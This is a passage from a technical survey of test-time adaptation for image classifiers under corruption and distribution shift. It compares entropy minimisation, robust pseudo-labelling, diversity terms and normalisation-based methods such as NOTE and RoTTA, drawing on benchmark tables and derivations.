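$$L_{\text{SLR}}=-\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

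Because this loss has no lower bound, they freeze $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the network's last stage, which keeps the logits in check.

ImageNet poses a problem for a diversity term computed on one batch. A batch of 64 images contains at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, so even perfect, fully confident predictions have an average far from uniform. Mummadi and colleagues therefore use a running average of the predictions,

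$$\hat{p}_t=0.9\,\hat{p}_{t-1}+0.1\,\hat{p}_{\text{batch}},$$

and penalise its distance from the uniform distribution. The average mostly reflects the last ten batches or so, about 640 images. Without the diversity term, SLR's accuracy fell to 0% on some of the held-out corruptions.

Their experiments include a version of SHOT that updates only affine parameters. "TENT+" is TENT with the diversity term and a frozen last stage, and adding centroid pseudo-labels to TENT+ gives this restricted SHOT. They tested these methods on a standard ResNet-50 and on one with SHOT's bottleneck, weight normalisation and label smoothing. The table gives mean accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, after five passes.

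| Method | Standard network | SHOT-style network |
|---|---|---|
| TENT+ | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| TENT+ with centroid pseudo-labels | 48.0 | 49.8 |
| SLR | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| SLR with centroid pseudo-labels | 48.4 | 51.3 |

Plain TENT averaged 39.9% accuracy on the standard network after five passes, down from 46.4% after one. Under contrast changes, its accuracy fell from 27.5% to 1.3%, while TENT+ had 24.1% after five passes and SLR had 50.7%. Together, the diversity term and the frozen last stage therefore prevent most of the damage from long adaptation, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

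The centroid pseudo-labels hardly help TENT+ and make SLR worse. SHOT's source training adds one to two points to TENT+ and nothing to SLR. So for corrupted ImageNet images, the diversity term looks like the part of SHOT most worth keeping. Even SLR could still improve, since training the affine parameters with the true labels gave 65.0%.

Training only the affine parameters also worked well on VisDA-C, where Wang and colleagues had seen a benefit from training more of the network. Mummadi and colleagues used a network similar to SHOT's and raised accuracy from 46.1% to 81.8% with entropy and the diversity term, and to 82.3% with SLR. Full SHOT, which trains the whole feature extractor, reached 82.9%.

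### When the classes are unbalanced

The diversity term assumes that every class is about equally common. CIFAR-10-C has exactly 1,000 images of each class per corruption, and ImageNet-C is also balanced, so these benchmarks suit the term unusually well, whereas real data are often imbalanced.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy and 10% show disease. A model that classifies every scan correctly and with full confidence has an entropy of 0 and a diversity term of −0.33. If an equally confident model mislabels 40% of all the scans as diseased when they are healthy, its entropy is still 0 but its diversity term is −0.69. The second model therefore has a lower information maximisation loss, despite its errors.

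Missing classes cause the same problem. When the target contains only some of the source classes, Liang and colleagues drop the diversity term and ignore centroids with very few images. On a version of Office-Home with 25 of the 65 classes, entropy minimisation alone then raised accuracy from 62.8% to 76.8%, and adding the centroid pseudo-labels raised it to 79.3%. They do not explain why entropy minimisation alone helped here but was harmful when all 65 classes were present.

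Danilowski and colleagues used SHOT to adapt a network to noisy CIFAR-10-C images from only two of the ten classes. Accuracy over all ten classes rose from 26.9% to 57.4%, which means much of what the network learned about the noise carried over to the other eight. But accuracy improved by a factor of only 1.3 on the two classes used for adaptation, compared with 2.2 on the others. The diversity term may be one reason, because it pushes the network to spread its predictions across all ten classes even when the images come from two. The choice of classes also affected the scores, since the unadapted network labelled a disproportionate number of noisy images as frogs.

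The diversity term can use the true class frequencies if they are known. Mummadi and colleagues define their term as the distance between the average prediction and any class distribution, which is uniform by default. With a target of 90% healthy and 10% diseased, the penalty in the hospital example is 0 for the correct model and 0.51 for the model that predicts equal numbers. A hospital may know these frequencies from its records, but they are usually unknown for a deployed camera. Even correct overall frequencies don't help if images of the same class arrive together, because the frequencies in each batch then differ from the overall ones.

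## Which parameters and which loss: the self-learning study of Rusak and Schneider

TENT trains only the affine parameters and minimises entropy, and Wang and colleagues reported few results for alternatives to either choice. Rusak and colleagues varied both. They call any method that trains a network on its own predictions "self-learning". Their main comparisons use a ResNet-50 with re-estimated batch statistics, so differences between runs come from the gradient steps. They used the held-out corruptions to tune the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, both for entropy minimisation and for the competing methods.

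### Four losses for unlabelled images

The study describes each loss in terms of a teacher network, which labels the target images, and a student network, which learns from those labels. Both start as copies of the source model. Let $t_j$ be the teacher's probability for class $j$, $p_j$ the student's, and $i$ the class with the highest teacher probability.

| Loss | Formula for one image |
|---|---|
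| Hard pseudo-labelling | $-\log p_i$ |
| Soft pseudo-labelling | $-\sum_j t_j\log p_j$ |
| Entropy minimisation | $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | $(1-p_i^{\,q})/q$ |

Hard pseudo-labelling treats the teacher's top class as the correct label, while soft pseudo-labelling uses all of the teacher's probabilities. Entropy minimisation has no separate teacher and uses the student's current probabilities as both prediction and target. Rusak and colleagues propose robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), which keeps the hard label but replaces cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed for training sets that contain wrong labels. This loss has a parameter $q$. It approaches the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_i$, as $q$ approaches 0, and equals $1-p_i$ at $q=1$. They used $q=0.8$.

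Soft pseudo-labelling gives a weak training signal when the student starts as a copy of its teacher. Its gradient for logit $j$ is $p_j-t_j$, which is close to zero because the two models' predictions are almost identical. On the held-out corruptions, soft pseudo-labelling reached an mCE of 60.1%, practically the same as the 60.2% from new batch statistics alone, while hard pseudo-labelling reached 53.8%.

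### The effect of one wrong label

For the generalised cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}=-p_i^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i^{\,q}\left(p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=i]\right).$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_i^{\,q}$, so a label counts for less when the student finds it unlikely.

Suppose a batch holds ten images. For nine of them, the model predicts the correct class with a probability of 0.9, and this class becomes the pseudo-label. The tenth is so badly corrupted that its top class is wrong and has a probability of only 0.1. The table shows the summed sizes of the gradients on the logits of the pseudo-labelled classes.

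| | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nine correct labels | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| One wrong label | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Share from the wrong label | 50% | 15% |

With cross-entropy, the wrong label has half of the total influence, as much as the nine correct ones together, because the loss is steepest where the student assigns the label the lowest probability. The generalised loss cuts that share to about a seventh. It also has an upper limit of $1/q$, or 1.25 per image, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded.

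If class 2 is the right answer for the earlier image, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model has made a confident mistake. The gradient on the logit of class 1 is −0.312 for entropy minimisation, −0.300 for hard pseudo-labelling and −0.226 for RPL. All three losses therefore make the wrong class more likely, although RPL's step is smaller.

A simpler way to limit wrong labels is to discard images below a confidence threshold. Rusak and colleagues found that requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the mCE of hard pseudo-labelling from 53.8% to 51.9%. RPL did best without a threshold, at 49.7%, and a threshold of 0.9 raised its mCE to 51.8%. Its loss already gives uncertain images little weight, so discarding them mostly wastes data. The choice of $q$ also has little effect on RPL, with values from 0.5 to 0.9 giving an mCE between 49.1% and 49.5%. How often the teacher changes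 matters more. A fixed teacher gave 54.0%, one that copied the student after each pass gave 49.7%, and one that copied it after every step gave 49.2%.

### Results on ImageNet-C

These are the scores of ResNet-50 on the 15 test corruptions.

| Method | mCE |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| BN statistics only | 62.2 |
| TENT | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimisation, tuned | 51.6 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 50.5 |

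Batch statistics account for 14.5 points and TENT's entropy steps for another 8.7. Tuning adds 1.9 points, and the change of loss adds 1.1. The last difference is small but much larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds, which was only a few hundredths of a point. EATA, a later method that selects which images to learn from, scored 51.2%. By Rusak and colleagues' own figures, only RPL outperforms it, although they write that both of their losses do.

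RPL's advantage also depends on the number of passes over the data. On the held-out corruptions, at the learning rate chosen for both losses, entropy minimisation was ahead after one pass, with 50.0% error against 51.1%. After five passes, RPL had improved to 48.9%, while entropy minimisation had worsened to 53.5%. The test scores therefore come from one pass of entropy minimisation and five of RPL. Five passes may be acceptable for an archive of photographs, but RPL's lead is of little use for a camera that processes each image only once.

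On small images the order is reversed. A wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than usual, had an error of 13.3% on CIFAR-10-C with entropy minimisation and 13.7% with RPL. The study doesn't settle why, but there may be fewer wrong pseudo-labels to guard against on CIFAR-10-C. With new batch statistics, this network misclassified 14.4% of the images, whereas a ResNet-50 misclassifies about half of those in ImageNet-C.

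Rusak and colleagues left a diversity term out of both losses to keep the comparison simple. This omission affects the error more than the choice between the two losses does. At severity 5, the error is 54.6% with RPL and 54.7% with entropy minimisation, but 46.9% with SLR, the confidence loss that Mummadi and colleagues combine with a diversity term.

### Networks trained on more data

Re-estimating the statistics had not improved the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, but gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ helped a great deal. The table gives mCE in per cent.

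| Network | Unadapted | BN statistics | Entropy | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million extra images | 28.3 | not used | 23.0 | 22.0 |

A network's stored statistics can therefore need no correction even when the network is badly adjusted to corrupted images. The Instagram network led the one trained on ImageNet alone by about 15 points before adaptation and about 2 points after. EfficientNet-L2, the largest network in the study, kept its stored statistics throughout, so all of its gain came from adapting the affine parameters.

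The gains extend to some shifts that are not corruptions. RPL lowered ResNet-50's error on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R to 54.1%, compared with 59.9% for new normalisation statistics. Rusak and colleagues also assembled a harder dataset, ImageNet-D, which sorts pictures of ImageNet classes into six styles. There, RPL lowered EfficientNet-L2's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised its error on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues suspect that a model with so many errors produces pseudo-labels too poor to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 started with a higher error on infographics, 89.6%, and RPL lowered it to 85.1%.

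### Last layer, full network or affine parameters

With RPL as the loss, Rusak and colleagues trained three different parts of ResNet-50 and scored them on the held-out corruptions.

| Parameters trained | mCE |
|---|---|
| None, stored statistics | 69.5 |
| Last layer | 60.2 |
| Full network | 51.5 |
| Affine parameters | 48.9 |

Training only the last layer scored the same as using new batch statistics with no training, so training the classifier contributed nothing. That makes sense if the corruption has already damaged the features that reach the classifier. Training the affine parameters worked best, although they are a tiny part of the network. The study gives their number as 5.3 thousand, but those in ResNet-50's normalisation layers add up to 53,120, so the printed figure is probably too small by a factor of ten.

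Training the full network lowered the mCE by 18 points, almost 9 more than adapting the statistics alone. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who report that full updates never improved on the unadapted model. The two experiments differ in loss and tuning, and either could explain the disagreement. A full update changes hundreds of times as many parameters as an update of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and a learning rate that suits $\gamma$ and $\beta$ may be far too high for the filters. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues expected the best choice of parameters to depend on the architecture, the loss and the tuning.

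Updating all the weights can still increase error. Rusak and colleagues trained a small group-normalised network on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to the corrupted version of the dataset. Its error was 18.6% without adaptation, 18.0% after entropy minimisation on the affine parameters, and 20.3% after entropy minimisation on all weights. Updating all weights with RPL, a robust loss, gave 19.6%, which is lower than with entropy minimisation on all weights but still higher than without adaptation.

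The same experiment shows how much the normalisation layer matters. A batch-normalised copy of the network started at 25.8% error. Updating the normalisation statistics reduced this to 18.7%, and training the affine parameters with the entropy objective reduced it further to 13.1%. That training therefore lowered error by 5.6 points with batch normalisation, compared with 0.6 points with group normalisation. On ImageNet-C, RPL improved the mCE of a group-normalised ResNet-50 trained on extra data by only 0.6 points.

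For a vision transformer, the order of the parameter sets is reversed. A small one had an mCE of 62.3% before adaptation, 51.8% after training its affine parameters and 43.5% after training all its weights. Training intermediate sets of parameters gave errors between the last two. The reversal may not be due to the architecture alone, because the loss also changed. Rusak and colleagues adapted the transformer with DINO, the method used to pretrain it, in which a student learns to match a teacher's soft outputs. They didn't repeat the comparison with entropy minimisation or RPL. The result is consistent with SHOT's large lead over TENT on a vision transformer, since SHOT trained far more of the network, but those two methods also used different losses.

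### Mixing channels: MixTTA

If training all weights is risky and the affine parameters are too limited, something in between might do better. Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *MixTTA* that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are limited because they treat each channel separately. Suppose two channels carry the values $a$ and $b$ on a clean image, and a corruption turns them into $a+0.5b$ and $b$. Subtracting half of the second channel from the first restores the clean values, which rescaling and shifting each channel on its own cannot do.

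Jung and colleagues offer evidence of such effects by comparing the covariance matrices of clean and corrupted features in a vision transformer. The difference grows with severity and is largest in the early layers. But a covariance matrix also contains each channel's variance, and rescaling the channels separately changes all its entries. The measurement is therefore consistent with mixing between channels but doesn't isolate it.

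Their module adds a mixing term to the normalisation layer. For standardised features $\hat{x}$ with $C$ channels,

$$y=\gamma\odot \hat{x}+(AB)^{\top}\hat{x}+\beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel, $A$ has $C$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $C$ columns. A full mixing matrix would need $C^2$ new parameters per layer, whereas this product needs $2Cr$. With 768 channels and $r=4$, that is 6,144 instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the layer initially behaves as it did before.

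Two further rules constrain the new term. One adjusts $B$ to keep the diagonal of $AB$ at zero, so that only $\gamma$ scales individual channels. The other shrinks the gradient along the direction in which the mixed features vary most. Jung and colleagues observed that, without this second rule, repeated entropy steps strengthened one direction until it dominated the rest and accuracy fell.

They added the module to TENT and to four later methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. TENT's average accuracy on a vision transformer rose from 51.2% to 55.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from snow, where accuracy rose 39 points to 57.2%, and frost, where it rose 20 points to 41.6%. Average accuracy on the other 13 corruptions barely changed, and accuracy on shot and impulse noise fell by about four points. For TENT, the module mainly prevented adaptation from failing on snow and frost. ReCAP, a later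 method that is already more stable without the module, gained more evenly, from 64.0% to 64.9%, which is better evidence that mixing itself helps.

Adaptation works only when its freedom is limited. With TENT, accuracy was 53.7% at $r=1$, 55.2% at $r=4$ and 54.6% at $r=16$, but a full mixing matrix reduced it to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Jung and colleagues compared the values of $r$ on the test corruptions themselves, so the result for $r=4$ may be slightly optimistic.

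On a group-normalised ResNet, the module helped four of the five methods in the basic setting. It lowered the average accuracy of the fifth, DeYO, from 45.3% to 44.4%, mostly because accuracy on fog dropped from 56.3% to 20.2%. There are no results for batch normalisation, so it is unknown whether mixing would improve on the 50.5% mCE that RPL reached with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ alone.

### Adapting the activation function: AcTTA

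A convolutional network usually passes its normalised values through an activation function. The common choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If a corruption pushes useful values below zero, ReLU discards them and blocks the gradient that could bring them back. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, therefore train the activation function itself. They replace a function $\phi$ with

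$$g(x)=\phi(x-c)+\left[\lambda_{-}+(\lambda_{+}-\lambda_{-})\,\sigma(\kappa(x-c))\right](x-c),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ sets how sharp it is. The learned quantities are the centre $c$, which moves the threshold, and the two slopes. With all three at zero, $g$ is the original function. For a ReLU, training can give $g$ a slope of $\lambda_-$ far below the threshold, where the slope was 0, and $1+\lambda_+$ far above it, where the slope was 1.

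The table gives errors at severity 5, with entropy as the loss for both TENT and AcTTA.

| Network and benchmark | Unadapted | BN statistics | TENT | AcTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| Wide ResNet-40, CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-C | 62.1 | none to replace | 53.9 | 51.8 |

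AcTTA is about 1.5 to 2 points better in each row, but its advantage is less reliable with stronger losses. On ResNet-50, it raised the error of two later adaptation methods, ROID from 59.2% to 59.7% and CMF from 59.1% to 60.0%. The ImageNet-C tests use only 5,000 images per corruption, which allows few updates. With all 50,000 images, the tuned entropy minimisation of Rusak and colleagues reduced the same architecture's error to 54.7%, so the length of the stream can matter far more than the choice between these two sets of parameters.

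On the wide ResNet-28, Kim and colleagues got their lowest error, 17.0%, by freezing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and training only the activation parameters. Training both sets of parameters together gave 18.1%. They conclude that the two sets overlap in batch-normalised networks, but the frozen version also used a learning rate ten times as high.

In a wide ResNet the activation directly follows the normalisation layer, so subtracting $c$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by $c$. Training $c$ alone reached 17.5%, compared with 18.5% for TENT. About two thirds of AcTTA's gain over TENT on this network can therefore be achieved without a new kind of activation function. That part of the gain may come from the higher learning rate, from keeping $\gamma$ fixed or from training fewer layers.

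AcTTA doesn't address the objection behind MixTTA, because it still learns separate values for each channel. On the wide ResNet-28, Kim and colleagues also tried one set of values per layer, which gave an error of 18.8%, and separate values for every location, which gave 58.8%. As with MixTTA, a moderate number of parameters worked best. The vision transformer again differed, doing better when $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the activation parameters were all free to change.

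### Calibration and clean accuracy

Nado and colleagues found that new batch statistics make a single network's confidence more reliable on corrupted images. Self-learning makes it less reliable, because its losses reward confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Rusak and colleagues report that self-learning raised the average expected calibration error on ImageNet-C from 2.3% to 10.6%, and from 2.9% to 18.7% at severity 5. A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a doctor could miss more mistakes after adaptation, even if the network makes fewer mistakes overall.

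The study reports the same averages and standard deviations for entropy minimisation and RPL at every severity. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the table can't show which loss does more harm. The starting error also hardly changes with severity, which suggests that the "unadapted" network may already have had new batch statistics.

Adaptation to corrupted images can also reduce accuracy on clean ones. To measure this, Rusak and colleagues kept the adapted $\gamma$ and $\beta$ but matched the batch statistics to clean images again. Adaptation to severity 5 reduced clean accuracy from 74.2% to 69.8% with RPL and to 68.0% with entropy minimisation, while adaptation to severity 1 did not reduce it. A camera's network adapted to thick fog would therefore need its original affine parameters restored when the fog clears, because correcting the statistics alone would not recover the lost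 accuracy.

### Too many passes

Long adaptation can erase the gains. The table shows ResNet-50's mCE on the held-out corruptions over five passes. Every column starts at 60.2%, the mCE with new batch statistics alone.

| Passes | Entropy, rate 0.0001 | Entropy, rate 0.001 | Entropy, rate 0.01 | RPL, rate 0.001 | RPL, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 112.9 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
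| 5 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 131.2 | 48.9 | 76.3 |

Entropy minimisation at the highest learning rate shown does worse than AlexNet by the third pass. RPL degrades less at a high rate but also fails in the end. A low rate only postpones the choice of when to stop, and the best stopping point cannot be identified without labels.

Rusak and colleagues avoid the failure by choosing the learning rate and number of passes on the held-out corruptions. Those settings transferred well to ImageNet-D, where they gave a better average score than settings chosen on the other picture styles. They did not always transfer within ImageNet-C. For the group-normalised ResNet-50, the chosen entropy settings lowered the mCE on the held-out corruptions from 49.6% to 48.8%, but raised it on the test corruptions from 55.0% to 56.4%, an increase that a user without labels would not have noticed.

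### The two-point model

Rusak and colleagues study when self-learning is stable in a problem small enough to solve. The network is a single weight vector $w$, there are two classes, and they analyse only two images. For an image $x$ the output is $y=x^{\top}w$, and the probability of the first class is $\sigma(y/\tau)=1/(1+e^{-y/\tau})$. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the prediction less confident by moving this probability towards 0.5. The student has temperature $\tau_s$ and the teacher has temperature $\tau_t$.

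In pseudo-labelling, the gradient treats the teacher's probability as a fixed target. For one image, the gradient with respect to the student's output is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial y_s}=\frac{1}{\tau_s}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{y_s}{\tau_s}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{y_t}{\tau_t}\right)\right],$$

which is zero when $y_s=(\tau_s/\tau_t)\,y_t$. Suppose $\tau_s=1$ and the teacher's output is 1. If $\tau_t=0.5$, the student moves towards an output of 2, the teacher copies it, and the next target is 4. If $\tau_t=2$, the targets are 0.5, then 0.25, and the output fades to zero. The network is then undecided about every image. To avoid this, pseudo-labelling needs $\tau_s>\tau_t$. Hard labels always satisfy the condition, because they correspond to a teacher temperature of zero. With equal temperatures nothing moves, which matches the failure of soft pseudo-labelling to improve on the batch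 statistics.

In entropy minimisation the target changes along with the student, and the gradient passes through both. Near $y=0$, the loss for one image is approximately

$$\ell(y)\approx\log 2-\frac{y^2}{8\tau_s}\left(\frac{2}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right).$$

If the bracket is positive, the loss falls as $y$ moves away from zero, so gradient descent leaves the undecided state. This gives the weaker condition $\tau_s>\tau_t/2$. The full proof treats both images at once and reaches the same two conditions. When Rusak and colleagues varied the temperatures on CIFAR-10-C, adaptation helped or failed in roughly the regions the model predicts. The conditions narrow the search for temperatures, but how quickly a network fails outside them also depends on the learning rate and starting point.

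They say a model collapses when all its outputs fade to zero, but this differs from the failure in which a model confidently gives every image the same class. The temperature conditions in the two-point model do not rule out that second failure. Ordinary entropy minimisation sets both temperatures to 1, which comfortably meets its condition, yet it reached an mCE of 131.2% after five passes at the high learning rate.

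## Small, correlated and mixed batches: NOTE, RoTTA and DELTA

Most of the results so far come from streams that suit adaptation, with large, shuffled batches that contain many classes and a single corruption. A car's camera on a motorway records mostly other cars, frame after frame, and the light changes within seconds when the car enters a tunnel. On streams like this, re-estimating the batch statistics or using TENT can give worse results than no adaptation.

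### How batch statistics go wrong

Suppose one channel helps tell cars from pedestrians. On clean images its value is 1 for a car and −1 for a pedestrian, and the stored mean is 0. Fog adds 3 to every value and darkness subtracts 3. The table shows the values after the layer subtracts the batch mean.

| Batch | Batch mean | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians in fog | 3 | 1 | −1 |
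| Only cars in fog | 4 | 0 | none present |
| One image in fog | 4 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars and pedestrians, half in fog, half in the dark | 0 | 4 or −2 | 2 or −4 |

In the first batch, subtracting the mean removes the fog and keeps the classes apart. When the batch holds only cars, its mean includes the signal for "car", so the layer subtracts that too. A single image ends at 0 whatever it shows. In a real convolutional layer, it would keep its pattern across locations but lose the channel's average level. Two random images belong to the same class half the time, and the layer then removes their class signal as well. In the mixed batch, the mean of 0 fits neither fog nor darkness, and a car in the dark now has a lower value than a pedestrian in fog. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all the values equally, so it cannot restore the order.

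Correlated batches can also make entropy minimisation harmful. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain that minimising entropy pushes the boundary between classes away from the images in the batch. After several batches of cars, the boundary may move past the pedestrians, so that the model classifies them as cars too. When they ran entropy minimisation on a stream sorted by class, accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates, but the collapse was not visible in the entropy curves.

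### Building a correlated stream

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have no natural order, so researchers have to create one. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, divide the stream into $T$ pieces. For each class $c$ they draw a list of $T$ proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$q_c\sim\text{Dir}_T(\delta).$$

They divide the class's images among the pieces in these proportions and join the pieces end to end. With ten pieces and a large $\delta$, each piece gets about 100 of the 1,000 dog images in CIFAR-10-C. With a small $\delta$, one piece might get 900. The usual setting is $\delta=0.1$. ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class for each corruption, too few for this procedure, so Gong and colleagues sorted that stream instead.

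The corruption can also change along the stream. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) lists four settings, depending on whether the corruption changes and whether the classes are correlated. The hardest setting combines changing corruption with correlated classes. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) introduced it as "practical test-time adaptation" in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, together with their method RoTTA.

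How hard a stream is depends on the number of pieces and the batch size as well as on $\delta$. At $\delta=0.1$ on CIFAR-100-C, Yuan and colleagues measured an error of 52.9% with new batch statistics, while Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) measured 64.8% in *DELTA*. The unadapted networks in the two papers had almost the same error, 46.4% and 46.5%. Methods can therefore be compared safely only on results from the same paper.

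These streams also correlate only the labels. Two neighbouring images may show two different dogs, whereas neighbouring video frames show the same dog from nearly the same angle. *ADVMEM* (2025) therefore builds its benchmark from tracklets, sequences of images that follow one object through a video.

### NOTE: correcting each image separately

NOTE changes the normalisation layer so that it can process one image at a time. Its instance-aware batch normalisation starts from the stored mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ of a channel. It compares them with the mean $\tilde\mu$ over the $L$ locations of the current image, and corrects the stored mean only if the difference is too large to be chance:

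$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \alpha\,\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{L}}\right),\qquad
\psi(x;\lambda)=\begin{cases}x-\lambda & x>\lambda\\ x+\lambda & x<-\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A similar rule corrects the variance. Gong and colleagues use $\alpha=4$. With $\alpha=0$ the layer uses only the image's own statistics, and with a very large $\alpha$ it uses only the stored ones.

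Suppose $\bar\sigma=1$ and the grid has 64 locations, which gives a threshold of $4/8=0.5$. A foggy car has a mean of 4, so the layer subtracts 3.5 and leaves 0.5. A foggy pedestrian has a mean of 2, so the layer subtracts 1.5 and also leaves 0.5. The rule limits how far an image's average level can be from the stored mean, but in heavy fog it also erases the difference between the classes in this channel. If the stored mean moves to 3, the difference returns, with the car at 0.5 and the pedestrian at −0.5.

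NOTE updates the stored statistics using a memory of 64 images, which it keeps balanced across predicted classes. Once the memory is full, a new image whose predicted class is not the most common in the memory replaces a random image from the most common class. If its predicted class is the most common, it replaces a random image of that class with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of images of that class in the memory and $n_c$ the number seen so far. This gives early and late images a similar chance of being kept. After every 64 test images, NOTE moves the stored statistics 1% of the way towards those of the memory and takes one entropy-minimisation step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The paper says that the method stores only predicted labels, but its algorithm also stores the images.

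The table gives errors in per cent at severity 5 for an 18-layer ResNet. "Correlated" means $\delta=0.1$ on the CIFAR sets and the sorted stream on ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
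| BN statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

On the CIFAR sets, NOTE's error hardly depends on the order of the images. On shuffled streams, its error is higher than TENT's by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.1 points on CIFAR-100-C. If the user knows that the stream is shuffled, NOTE can run without its memory and at ten times the learning rate, which brought its error to 17.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.0% on CIFAR-100-C. NOTE also beat TENT on shuffled ImageNet-C, but the TENT baseline was probably poorly tuned. It scored exactly the same as BN statistics alone, whereas TENT gained 11 points over them in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

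NOTE also needs a different source model. Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with the new layer from the start and fine-tuned the ImageNet network for 30 epochs. When they inserted the layer into a finished network without retraining, the error on correlated streams rose from 21.1% to 24.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 47.0% to 55.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Both errors are still far lower than TENT's. Balancing the memory by class mattered much less. A memory that kept a random sample of past images gave errors of 20.5% and 48.2%.

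BN statistics also did harm on real driving video with simulated rain, raising the error from 12.3% to 35.4%, while TENT raised it to 39.6%. NOTE lowered the error to 10.9%, but its results varied by several points between runs, so the harm from batch statistics is clearer than the benefit of NOTE.

### RoTTA: slow statistics, a memory and a teacher

RoTTA works on an ordinary batch-normalised network and needs no retraining. Its layers start with the stored training statistics and move them slowly towards those of a 64-image memory:

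$$\mu_g\leftarrow 0.95\,\mu_g+0.05\,\mu_{\text{memory}},\qquad \sigma_g^2\leftarrow 0.95\,\sigma_g^2+0.05\,\sigma^2_{\text{memory}}.$$

The memory gives each predicted class an equal share of the space. Within a class, RoTTA decides which image to drop by a score that combines its age $A$, counted in test images, with its prediction entropy $U$:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}}+\frac{U}{\log C}.$$

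A new image replaces the stored image with the highest score only if the new image scores lower. An image that is 64 steps old and has 10% of the maximum entropy scores $0.73+0.10=0.83$. A new image with half the maximum entropy scores $0.50+0.50=1.00$, so RoTTA keeps the older image, whose prediction is more certain.

RoTTA trains with a teacher and a student. The student learns to give a heavily altered version of each stored image the same probabilities that the teacher gives a lightly altered version. Older images count for less, with a weight of 0.50 for a new image and 0.27 for one that is 64 steps old. Only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ change. The teacher makes the predictions, and it moves only 0.1% of the way towards the student after each student update, so one bad batch has little effect on the output.

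Yuan and colleagues tested RoTTA on correlated streams that passed through the 15 corruptions one after another, without resetting the model. The table gives average errors in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| BN statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| TENT | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with TENT's batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
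| RoTTA without the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with plain entropy minimisation | 78.2 | 95.0 |

NOTE's error rose from 45.7% at the start of the CIFAR-100-C stream to about 98% at the end, so balancing the batches was not enough to keep entropy minimisation stable while the corruption changed. RoTTA fails in much the same way if entropy minimisation replaces its teacher. It also loses nearly all its advantage with ordinary batch statistics, so it depends on both the teacher and its own normalisation statistics. The order of the corruptions matters little, since ten different orders gave average errors of 26.2% and 35.9%.

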